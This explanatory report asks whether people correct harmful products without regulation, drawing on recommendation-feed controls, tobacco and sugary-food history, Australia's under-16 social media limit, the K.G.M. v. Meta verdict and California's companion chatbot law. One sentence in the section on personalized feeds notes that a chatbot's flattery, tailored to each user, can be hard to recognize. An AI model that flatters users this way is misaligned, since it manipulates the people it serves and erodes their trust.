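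Some participants may have just done what the instructions seemed to suggest. But the researchers also told a randomly chosen half that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These participants rated 3.6 more songs on average than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, although nobody had asked them to do either.

Many participants also said they steered their feeds outside the experiment, for example by using private browsing or keeping several accounts. One pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk music. Cen and colleagues estimate that about 47% of participants steer their own feeds, but this figure is rough because they had ChatGPT sort the written answers ten times and the results varied widely.

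The experiment shows that people try to steer their recommendations, but it couldn't test whether they succeed because the songs were random. Participants were also trying to get better recommendations, not to use the player less. Someone who steers a video feed well may enjoy it more and find it even harder to stop watching.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls over recommendations. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on 22,722 volunteers who shared data about their recommendations. The volunteers rejected videos they didn't want, and a randomized experiment measured how well each control kept similar ones from appearing.

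| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who would have seen ten similar videos would still see about nine after clicking "Not interested." One participant told Mozilla that the unwanted material "always comes back."

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect on TikTok. They gave several automated accounts the same viewing history, copied from an account that had watched cooking videos. Each account then went through 200 more videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested." The last figure was about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

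The researchers then ran 15 tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten of them. Next, they had some accounts start watching the topic again and compared them with accounts that kept rejecting it. By this comparison, the topic returned in 11 of the 15 tests for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in five of the 15 for accounts that had used the button.

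The automated accounts rejected every video they identified as on the topic, which few people would do. This may explain part of the difference from Mozilla's results, though the platforms and years also differ. Many people may not know about TikTok's button, because they have to open the share menu or press and hold on a video to find it.

The accounts that started watching again are a useful model of someone with a self-control problem, who might mark betting videos "Not interested" in the afternoon and watch them at midnight. TikTok then gets two conflicting signals. The button seems to help users more with removing topics they don't want than with resisting topics that tempt them.

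Advice about these controls may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of how TikTok responds to users and found significant changes over three years.

### How sellers and platforms adapt

Advertisers can respond to banner blindness by removing the cues people have learned to associate with ads. A sponsored post in a social media feed has the same shape as a friend's post and appears in the same column, often with only a small label. People can't avoid it by ignoring one side of the page, and checking every post for a label takes more effort.

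Publishers can adapt without understanding why a tactic works. Nickl and colleagues point out that writers can copy whatever has attracted clicks before, which lets a style spread. *LOLA* (2024) reports that Upworthy's tests compared an average of 4.64 versions, each shown about 3,569 times. Choosing one version therefore took more than 16,000 showings. *LOLA* also describes a way of combining such tests with language models, which could make them more efficient.

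How well people learn to resist depends on how fast they learn compared with how fast sellers change their tactics. In a hypothetical example, a trick gets 10% of people to click the first time they see it, and each exposure makes it a tenth less effective. Over 20 exposures, the average click rate is 4.4%. If the seller switches to a new trick after every five exposures and people have to learn from scratch each time, the average is 8.2%. But if people recognize each new trick as a version of the old one, the average stays at 4.4%.

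### When users stay ahead

Users are most likely to learn to resist a tactic when it is visible, repeated and the same for everyone. Banner ads were all three. People saw them on page after page, usually in the same few places, and could ignore them without working out what each one was selling.

Clickbait is visible too, and people can warn each other about it. Some readers installed Downworthy, a browser extension that replaces words such as "Awesome" in headlines. But clickbait headlines differ less clearly from ordinary ones, and a publisher can withhold a little information without the headline looking like clickbait.

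A personalized feed gives people much less to learn from. Users can't see which videos the platform chose not to show them, or whether it has changed the ranking since yesterday. Their friends' feeds are different, so a friend's advice may not apply. Flattery from a chatbot can be just as hard to recognize, because the chatbot can tailor it to each user's circumstances.

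## Tobacco and processed food: how much changed without regulation

Smokers have had a better chance to learn about cigarettes than viewers have had with a personalized feed. Every pack of a brand holds the same product, American packs have carried a health warning since 1966, and most people have known someone who became ill from smoking. Graham used cigarettes as his example of a society developing antibodies. But American governments have also taxed and restricted cigarettes for decades, so only the part of the decline in smoking that would have happened without those measures counts as spontaneous correction.

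### From 42% to 9%

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked. By 2025, 9.1% did, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Cigarette Smoking and Electronic Cigarette Use*. The 2025 figure comes from a CDC survey that counts people as smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days, according to 560 The Answer's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low*.

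The share of adults who smoked fell by an average of a little over half a percentage point a year. A third still smoked in 1980, and about a fifth did in 2010.

Part of the decline in smoking was a shift to other products. The CDC reports that 6.7% of adults now use e-cigarettes. In 2022, 4.0% of students in their last year of high school had smoked a cigarette in the past 30 days, but 20.7% had vaped nicotine. Vaping probably improves the health of smokers who switch to it, but not of teenagers who would never have smoked. Marijuana may have replaced some cigarettes too. *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 17% of Americans said they smoke marijuana, tying the record, and 11% said they smoke cigarettes. These two trends alone don't show that cigarette smokers switched to marijuana.

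### What people did with the news

The 1964 report was front-page news, but its effect on smoking was small and brief. Federal figures show that cigarettes smoked per adult fell by about 3.5% that year and were almost back to their 1963 level by 1966.

Some groups reacted much more strongly. Aizer and Stroud (2010), in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, examined smoking among pregnant women from 1959 to 1966. More educated women cut their smoking immediately after the 1964 Surgeon General's report, while less educated women did not. The health of the more educated women's newborns also improved relative to that of other babies. Blood samples showed the same smoking pattern in cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, so the finding doesn't depend on the women reporting their smoking accurately.

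Educated women were also more likely to smoke less after the report if they lived among other educated women rather than less educated ones. A shared norm seems to have formed without a law, and within two years rather than the hundred that Graham feared.

Something similar happened in Britain after the Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking in 1962. *Smoking, Information and Education* finds that smoking fell among people with more schooling, but that owning a television, which gave people more access to the news, made no difference. The author takes this as a sign that the gap between education levels came from how people processed the information rather than whether they received it.

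In the United States, the gap in smoking between education levels became very wide. *The Public's Health* (Public Health Post, 2018) reports that when the decline began, between 40% and 45% of adults smoked at every level of education. Half a century later, 6.5% of college-educated adults smoked, compared with 23.1% of those with a high school education or less. A society can therefore correct for a harmful product on average while a large part of it corrects much less.

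Information had a larger effect when people heard it repeatedly, but a regulator had to require the repetition. From July 1967, the Federal Communications Commission required stations that ran cigarette commercials to broadcast anti-smoking messages too, under the Fairness Doctrine. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from January 1971, as *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (1981) recounts. Stations no longer had commercials to balance, so most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared, and smoking per adult rose for the next few years.

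The best evidence that customs changed comes from the 1970s. Cigarettes became cheaper relative to other goods for most of the decade, yet the share of adults who smoked fell from about 37% to 33%. A few states had begun to restrict smoking indoors, but most of the strong laws came later.

### Doubt, filters and "light" cigarettes

Tobacco companies tried to keep smokers uncertain about the risks. In January 1954, after experiments linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they denied that anyone had proved a link with lung cancer and promised to pay for research. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a memo: "Doubt is our product." Doubt could be effective because smokers who wanted to continue needed only a reason to think the question was still open.

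Tobacco companies also sold worried smokers cigarettes that looked safer. Filter cigarettes grew from about 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. One early brand, Kent, used asbestos in its filter. From the 1970s, "light" cigarettes promised less tar, and they did produce less in machine tests. Many had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. But smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes to get a certain amount of nicotine. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute concluded that the changes in cigarette design had not reduced disease among smokers.

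This market correction failed. Smokers noticed a harm, traced it to their cigarettes and switched to ones they thought were safer. They couldn't tell that the new ones were no safer, because lung cancer takes decades to appear and the only measurements available came from the smoking machine. Some of them might otherwise have quit. A federal law banned the word "light" on cigarette packs from 2010, and Marlboro Lights were then sold as Marlboro Gold.

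Companies adapted to restrictions as well. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* (Levy, Yuan and Li, 2018) describes how cigarette makers bought the largest smokeless tobacco firms from 2006 and promoted smokeless products for use where smoking was banned. The share of men aged 18 to 24 who used only smokeless tobacco rose from 1.8% in 2002 to 2.9% in 2015.

### Separating the laws from the learning

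Estimates of the effects of "tobacco control" often don't separate laws from voluntary change. *Tobacco control and the reduction in smoking-related premature deaths* (2014) credits it with preventing 8 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012, but the term covers the efforts of governments, charities and private companies.

Levy and colleagues use a model called SimSmoke, which starts with the American population of 1993, divided by age, sex and smoking status. Each year some people start smoking, some quit, some relapse and some die. When a government changes a policy, the model adjusts these rates by percentages taken from earlier research. Levy and colleagues then run the model again with every policy frozen at its 1993 level and compare the results.

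In the model, smoking among men falls from 25.6% in 1993 to 13.6% in 2017 under the actual policies, and to 20.9% if policies are frozen at 1993 levels. So 4.7 of the 12 percentage points, or about 39%, would have happened without any new policy, because people were already quitting faster than new smokers replaced them. But the frozen version keeps the taxes, warnings and advertising ban of 1993, so the 39% doesn't measure how much people corrected on their own.

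The model can also change one policy at a time:

| Change since 1993 | Reduction in men's smoking by 2017, compared with frozen policies |
|---|---|
| Higher prices | 24.5% |
| Smoke-free laws | 4.0% |
| Help with quitting | 3.4% |
| Stricter control of sales to minors | 2.0% |
| Media campaigns | 0.6% |
| Advertising limits | 0.5% |
| Health warnings | 0% |

The results for women are nearly the same. Warnings score zero because American cigarette warnings didn't change in this period, and advertising limits score low because the broadcast ban was already more than twenty years old. The table therefore measures what governments added after 1993, not how well each kind of policy works.

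The large effect of prices follows from an assumption about elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of smokers for each 1% rise in price. Levy and colleagues use −0.4 for people under 18, −0.3 for ages 18 to 24, −0.2 for ages 25 to 34 and −0.1 for ages 35 to 64. After inflation, a pack cost $1.75 in 1993 and $5.60 in 2012, or 3.2 times as much. With an elasticity of −0.2, the number of smokers falls to

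3.2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.79

of what it would have been, a reduction of 21%. If the true elasticity were −0.1, the reduction would be only 11%. Higher prices also change how many people start and quit in later years.

Most researchers accept that higher prices reduce smoking. Tobacconomics' *Tobacco Tax Increases Remain Most Effective Policy for Reducing Tobacco Use* quotes a review by the National Cancer Institute and the World Health Organization that calls higher taxes the "single most consistently effective tool." But Hansen, Sabia and Rees found in 2017 that state tax increases had little measurable effect on teenage smoking after 2007, although earlier increases had reduced it.

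Levy and colleagues also attribute 71% of the total policy effect to taxes, which is slightly misleading because they calculate it from the whole retail price. Between 2000 and 2015 the average price of a pack rose from about $3 to $6.25, while the average tax on it rose from 65 cents to just over $2.50. Taxes therefore account for about $1.85 of the $3.25 increase. Companies added much of the rest, partly to pay for a 1998 legal settlement with the states, so that part of the increase was not spontaneous either.

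An earlier version of SimSmoke, which begins in 1965, estimates that all policies together had reduced smoking by almost 55% by 2014. About 17% of adults smoked that year, so roughly 37% would have smoked without the policies. By this estimate, only about five percentage points of the 25-point fall since 1965 would have happened without the policies.

Five points is probably too low. In this version of the model, the Fairness Doctrine broadcasts produce as large a reduction as higher prices, about 24% each, although the broadcasts stopped in 1971. SimSmoke has no separate term for changing attitudes, so the estimated effect of the broadcasts may include the effect of everything else that people learned about smoking in those years. Some of the estimated effect of later policies may also be due to the changing customs that Graham described.

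### Vaping

Smoking has recently declined faster than models had projected. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* (Levy, Sánchez-Romero and colleagues, 2021) noted that simulations projected smoking would not drop below 10% for at least another two decades, but it did so in 2024.

Vaping may explain part of the error. The researchers used SimSmoke to predict how much smoking would have fallen between 2012 and 2018 if nobody had vaped, then compared the prediction with a large federal survey. Smoking fell by 21.9% among men, compared with a predicted 12.2%, and by 23.6% among women, compared with a predicted 12.8%. New policies mattered little in these years, since the model still predicts a fall of 9.1% among men with policies frozen at their 2012 levels.

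The extra decline was concentrated among young people. Smoking roughly halved among those aged 18 to 24, compared with the fall of about 5% that the model had predicted. Among people over 45, smoking did not clearly differ from the prediction.

Levy and colleagues attribute the whole gap to vaping but acknowledge that it could also reflect changing attitudes or policies the model leaves out. If vaping was the main cause, this is the clearest case in the history of tobacco of customers correcting through the market, though most of them kept using nicotine. No law required them to switch, but high cigarette taxes and smoking bans gave them reasons to.

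### Quitting without help

Smokers can repeatedly fail to quit and still succeed in the end. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports from CDC survey data that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. In the past year, 53.3% had tried to quit, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded in stopping for at least six months.

Most smokers who tried to quit did so without treatment. Among people who had tried to quit in the past year or had quit in the past two years, 38.3% used counseling or medication. In a 2010 review of research on unassisted quitting, Chapman and MacKenzie found that two-thirds to three-quarters of former smokers had stopped without help. Since 2002 the United States has had more former smokers than current ones.

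Yet a typical unaided attempt is likely to fail. In a 2004 review, Hughes, Keely and Naud found that 3% to 5% of people who try to quit without treatment are still not smoking six to twelve months later. The two findings are compatible because smokers try many times. If each attempt had a 4% chance of lasting, a smoker would need about 17 attempts to have an even chance of quitting (0.96 to the 17th power is 0.50).

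In randomized trials, nicotine patches and gum raise the chance of quitting by 50% to 60%. This benefit can be hard to see in surveys because people who find quitting hardest are more likely to ask for help. In the VanFrank data, 46.8% of smokers aged 45 to 64 used treatment and 5.6% had recently quit, compared with 28.3% and 15.3% of those aged 18 to 24.

Smokers with more education are only slightly more likely to want to quit, but they succeed much more often. Among adults aged 25 and over, 64.3% of smokers without a high school diploma wanted to stop, compared with 67.8% of those with a graduate degree. The rate of recent successful quitting was 4.0% in the less educated group and 16.8% in the more educated group, so a lack of motivation can't explain much of the gap. Less educated smokers may have more friends who smoke, more stress or worse access to treatment.

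Laws can also influence people who quit without treatment, so not all of them corrected spontaneously. Someone might quit without a patch or a counselor because a pack costs $8 and their office has banned smoking. We can't tell from the surveys how many of these people would have quit if cigarettes had been cheap and they could have smoked at their desks.

### Why people eat more of some foods

Nobody can give up food, so overeating is harder to correct than smoking. The food industry also has more ways to change what it sells than the tobacco industry does. Nutrition researchers use "ultra-processed" for industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and many ready meals.

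Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the first randomized trial of an ultra-processed diet in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals offered on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

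People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained an average of 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on it and lost the same amount on the other diet. They ate faster on the ultra-processed diet but rated the two kinds of meals about equally pleasant. The ultra-processed ingredients cost an estimated $106 a week, compared with $151 for the other diet.

The trial was short, and participants did not have to shop, cook or pay for their food. A Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues in 2024 found a larger difference, of about 800 calories a day, but it had only nine participants and each diet lasted a week.

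Dicken and colleagues ran a longer trial in England, published in 2025, with 55 adults who lived at home. The participants received ultra-processed food for eight weeks and minimally processed food for another eight, and both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. They lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. An ultra-processed diet need not cause weight gain if its makers choose the ingredients with health in mind, but most of the everyday products that people like best are not made that way.

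### Sixty years of dieting

Weight Watchers began in 1963, a few months before the Surgeon General's report on smoking. In federal health surveys that weigh and measure people, about 13% of American adults had obesity in the early 1960s, about 30% in 1999–2000 and 42% in 2017–2020. Over the same decades dieting became a large industry. By 2013–2016 half of adults said they had tried to lose weight in the past year, which is close to the share of smokers who try to quit.

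Fildes and colleagues studied the medical records of British patients and reported in 2015 that the yearly chance of reaching a normal weight was 1 in 210 for men with moderate obesity and 1 in 124 for women. Losing 5% of one's weight was far more common, but more than half of those who did so had regained the weight within two years. Obesity might have risen even faster without dieting, but we can't tell because there is no comparison group of countries where people didn't diet.

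Sugary drinks are a better example of spontaneous change. Bleich and colleagues found that 62% of American adults had one on a given day in 2003–2004, but only 50% did ten years later. Among children the share fell from 80% to 61%. No American city taxed these drinks to reduce their use until Berkeley, California, did so in 2015. Some schools had stopped selling them, in some cases because of state rules, but that can't explain the fall among adults. People had apparently learned that sugary drinks were bad for them and had water and diet drinks to switch to. Obesity kept rising, so people had corrected for one product rather than their whole diet.

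### When governments asked and when they required

Trans fat, which manufacturers made by partly hardening vegetable oil, raises the risk of heart disease, and shoppers can't see or taste it. From 2006 American food labels had to list it, and companies rushed to remove it so they could advertise products without it. The Food and Drug Administration estimated that average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. Much of that benefit went to people who never read a label, since they bought the same biscuits made with different fat. From 2018 the agency effectively banned the main source of trans fat to reduce what remained.

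New York City tried persuasion before it tried a ban, and Britain tried both a voluntary program and a tax on sugar at about the same time. They allow a rough comparison:

| Product | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York restaurant food, 2005–06 | Asked restaurants to stop using trans fat | About half used it both before and after |
| New York restaurant food, by late 2008 | Banned it | Fewer than 2% still used it |
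| British biscuits, cereals and similar foods, 2015–20 | Asked companies to cut sugar by 20% | Sugar content fell by 3.5% |
| British soft drinks, 2015–19 | Announced and then imposed a levy on sugary drinks | Sugar content fell by 43.7% |

The British comparison exaggerates the levy's advantage because sugar is easier to remove from a drink than from a biscuit. The New York comparison is fairer because it involves the same restaurants and the same fat.

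The British levy was unusual because Parliament designed it to change recipes. Since April 2018, companies have paid 18 pence a liter (recently a little more) on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, and a higher rate from 8 grams. They pay nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams. Companies had two years' notice, and many cut the sugar in their drinks to just under the threshold, though Coca-Cola kept its original recipe and paid the levy.

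Customers bought 14.9% more of the drinks the levy covered in 2019 than in 2015, but the total sugar in those drinks fell by about 35% because the sugar per litre fell by 43.7%. Some of the drop in sugar per litre came from people who switched to diet drinks. Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp estimated that reformulation produced more than 80% of the reduction in calories. Shoppers' choices produced the rest, and some of those choices were responses to higher prices. The total reduction was about 6,600 calories per person a year, or 18 a day, which is useful but small compared with the 508 calories in Hall's trial.

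Chile relied more on shoppers' choices. Since June 2016, packaged food and drink high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories has had to carry black octagonal warnings. The same law limited advertising these products to children and selling them in schools, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the labels. Taillie and colleagues found that households bought about 24% less of the sugary drinks that carried a warning than earlier trends predicted. In a later study of all food and drink, they found that calories from products with warnings fell by about the same percentage, but people bought more of other products, so total calories fell by only 3.5%, while sugar fell by 10%. Some of the reduction came from companies changing recipes to avoid the warnings.

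### A drug that reduces appetite

Obesity in the United States may have started to fall, after decades in which dieting failed to stop its rise. Gallup reported in October 2025 that the share of adults with obesity had dropped from 39.9% in 2022 to 37.0%. Over about the same period, the share who had taken injections such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) to lose weight more than doubled, to 12.4%. Obesity fell most among middle-aged people, who also used the drugs most.

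Gallup relies on self-reported weights, and its survey can't prove that the drugs caused the fall in obesity, but they could plausibly account for it. If 12.4% of adults have used the drugs, about a quarter of those users would need to have dropped below the obesity threshold to produce the 2.9-point fall. Losing 15% of their weight would take someone below that threshold if their body mass index started at 35 or less, and many users start in that range.

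Wilding and colleagues published the main trial of semaglutide in 2021. Everyone in the trial received advice on diet and exercise. Those who also got the drug lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those who got a placebo. In a follow-up study, people who had stopped receiving both the drug and the advice regained two-thirds of the lost weight within a year.

These drugs work by making people less hungry. The weight comes back when people stop taking them, which suggests that they have not learned to resist the food. The result could be called spontaneous because people choose to take the drugs and no law makes them, but it comes from a technical remedy that depends on a large investment in research, a prescription and, for most people, an insurer willing to pay.

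### How far the comparison with digital products goes

Smokers who want to quit mostly fail, and the people in the 2020 phone experiment who wanted to use their phones less did not cut back either. In both cases the harm comes later than the pleasure. Companies changed cigarettes and feeds in response to criticism, and users found it hard to judge whether the new versions were better. But three differences limit what the history of tobacco and food can predict.

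The most practical difference is that tobacco and sugar come in measurable doses, so governments could tax cigarettes by the pack and drinks by their sugar concentration. An hour on a phone might be a call to a sister or a string of videos at 1 a.m., and no agreed measure separates them. Most feeds are also free to use, so a government can't raise the price as it did with cigarettes, where higher prices accounted for most of the effect in the SimSmoke estimates. A tax on advertising revenue would be charged to the company and wouldn't make each extra hour cost the user more.

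Proof of harm was also much stronger for tobacco. Lifelong smokers die about ten years earlier on average than people who never smoke, and are at least 15 times as likely to get lung cancer. In the large experiments, leaving Facebook for several weeks improved well-being by less than 0.1 standard deviations. The harm to heavy users or children may be much greater, and is now in dispute in lawsuits over addictive design. But if the strong evidence against smoking took decades to change the behavior of half the population, evidence of a small average effect will probably change less.

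People also can't give up food the way they can give up cigarettes. A former smoker can follow the simple rule of never lighting another one, while a dieter has to decide several times a day how much is enough. Phones are more like food, because people use them for work, maps and messages from school, though a single app such as TikTok is easier to give up. In the food examples, the largest improvements came from changing the product. A platform could make a similar change by turning off autoplay for everyone, but YouTube or TikTok would then have to accept shorter sessions, much as soft drink makers cut sugar once the levy made it expensive.

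## Laws and lawsuits against addictive design, and their early results

Governments and courts have also begun to pressure the makers of digital products. Australia has told social media platforms to remove the accounts of children under 16, a California jury has awarded damages for harmful design, and two American states regulate companion chatbots.

A skeptic can take these measures as proof that private correction was not enough, since families who could handle the feeds themselves wouldn't need parliaments and courts to step in. An optimist can cite Graham's argument that laws pass only after customs have changed, which makes a new law a late stage of a society's learning. A successful law could show that societies correct in the end, but not that people cope without help.

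Just before Australia's age limit took effect, about two-thirds of parents at least somewhat supported it, yet more than half of children aged 10 to 15 had an account on a platform it covered. Almost a quarter of parents said they felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed, despite their concerns. This looks like a collective trap. It supports the optimist because families' views had changed, and the skeptic because their habits had not yet.

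### What happened to Australian accounts

Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. The law restricts only accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

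The regulator, eSafety, surveyed 4,121 children shortly before the law took effect and questioned some of them again about three months afterwards. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of the 803 children who took part both times and were still under 16:

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
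| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About 13% of the children went from having an account to having none, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only 3% of all the children went from having an account to not using any restricted platform. Children reported using social media as often as before.

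Few children needed sophisticated workarounds to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Some early official figures looked much better. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reports that account ownership dropped from 49.7% to 31.3%, and that platforms had restricted more than five million accounts. The percentages seem to come from a survey of parents, who may not know what their children do online. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23% to 33% after the law took effect. Some of the reported drop in ownership may therefore be due to children hiding their use.

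The figure of five million accounts also overstates the drop in the number of children with accounts. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer of them had an account. Many of the other accounts were probably inactive or duplicates, or belonged to children who kept an account elsewhere or opened a new one.

The change in what children believe about each other may matter more in the long run. The share who thought most children their age use social media fell by 11 points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by only four points. A child who stays mainly because friends are there might leave if they believed those friends were leaving. But four in five children still use these platforms, so the change in belief may not last once children see their classmates using them.

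### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 436 teenagers before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. Social media use tends to rise with age, so comparing the same teenagers before and after the law can mislead. To try to avoid this problem, the researchers compared those just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be much alike except that the law covers only the younger ones. They fitted one line to social media use by age below 16 and another above it, and treated any gap between the lines at 16 as the effect of the law.

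More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The study found no clear gap between teenagers just below and just above 16, but it was unlikely to detect one unless it was very large. The main estimate for daily use included only the 87 teenagers closest to the cutoff. It showed a five-point difference, with a plausible range from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The study observed little effect, as newspaper summaries say, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful one.

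A simpler comparison in the same data is more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, but rose from 80% to 89% among those 16 and over. Relative to the older group, daily use in the younger group fell by about 17 points, based on unrounded figures. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the researchers had not chosen this comparison as their test of the law, and nobody knows why use rose so much among the older teenagers.

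The comparison at 16 would also miss part of the law's effect if teenagers use an app because their friends do. If 15-year-olds left Snapchat, their 16-year-old friends would have less reason to open it, and use would fall on both sides of the cutoff. The comparison also can't show what happens to a ten-year-old who never opens an account, and most of the effect of a law meant to delay the start of a habit might take years to appear.

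### After the first drop

Records from children's devices suggest that the law's initial effect faded. Qustodio, which sells parental control software, analyzed data from 19,000 Australian families. Use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat fell when the law took effect and then began to recover. By July 2026, 26% of those aged 13 to 15 were using TikTok, one percentage point lower than before the law, according to the Irish Examiner's *Australia sees teenagers return to social media despite world’s first usage ban*. Over the same period, the share using WhatsApp, which the law doesn't cover, rose from 27% to 36%.

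Qustodio counts a child as a user after one visit of more than five minutes in a month, so it would miss children who cut down without quitting. Its customers are also parents who already supervise their children's devices. But the data don't depend on what children report, and they agree with a later survey. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a study, published in December, of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. In July, 105 of them said they had kept or opened an account since the law took effect, and their daily use was similar to that of another group surveyed in February 2024.

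So far, these results are better evidence of how the law is enforced than of what would happen if under-16s really lost their accounts. No platform had paid a fine by August, though the government had promised to double the maximum. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the communications minister said eSafety was preparing to take five services to court. Meta, which owns two of them, says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts and wants app stores or operating systems to check ages instead. Australia's High Court may also strike down the law. In November it heard two constitutional challenges, one from the online forum Reddit (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

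Stricter checks can have a larger effect. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after age checks began. Some of that fall must come from people using VPNs to disguise their location, because VPN subscriptions surged at the same time.

China's short-video apps offer a "Youth Mode" that restricts content. It works, but most teenagers don't use it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found no harmful videos among more than 8,500 collected in this mode on the apps Douyin and Kwai. In the accompanying survey of 683 young people, 41.5% of those aged 12 and 13 used Youth Mode, as did 30.6% of those aged 16 and 17.

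In June 2026 Britain announced a limit similar to Australia's, and more than two dozen governments have adopted or are seeking such measures. They are copying Australia before anyone knows whether its limit worked, so the spread of these laws reflects how worried people are rather than evidence that the laws are effective.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

Courts can act against a design without deciding who may use it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a young woman, K.G.M. in court papers, who said she had become hooked on YouTube and Instagram as a child. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

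The jurors found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). They also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. According to the Daily Journal, the jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence, which is enough in a California civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. Because they also found that the companies had acted with malice, they added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

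Meta's share comes to $4.2 million. With annual revenue of about $200 billion, the company takes in that much in roughly 11 minutes. But this was the first test trial among a large number of similar claims. A thousand awards of the same size would cost Meta $4.2 billion, enough to make a safer design worth considering.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The companies were still challenging it in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). The award doesn't require either company to change its product.

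The verdict is also about one person. A jury can be right that a design badly harmed K.G.M. even if the average user would feel only slightly better after a month without it. Regulators therefore have a reason to look at the heaviest users as well as the average.

Social media is free, so damages also can't reduce its use by raising the price, as the tobacco settlement did with cigarettes. They will reduce use only if companies respond by changing the design or keeping some users out.

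### Europe's case against the endless feed

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalized recommendations, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm users, including children.

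The Commission also considered TikTok's existing safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss its screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up its controls. The experiments on time limits give this view some support, since participants often gave themselves extra time. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, change how it recommends videos, and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

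TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding is like a formal charge, which the company can answer before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue only in a final decision. The February announcement did not require TikTok to change anything, so it does not yet show how people would behave with a less absorbing feed.

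If the Commission did force such a change, it would be a better test of whether design causes overuse than an age limit is, because users would keep their accounts and friends and only the features that make it hard to stop would change.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. Operators must also have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis service.

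Users the operator knows are minors get more protection. The chatbot must remind them that it isn't human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People who are harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

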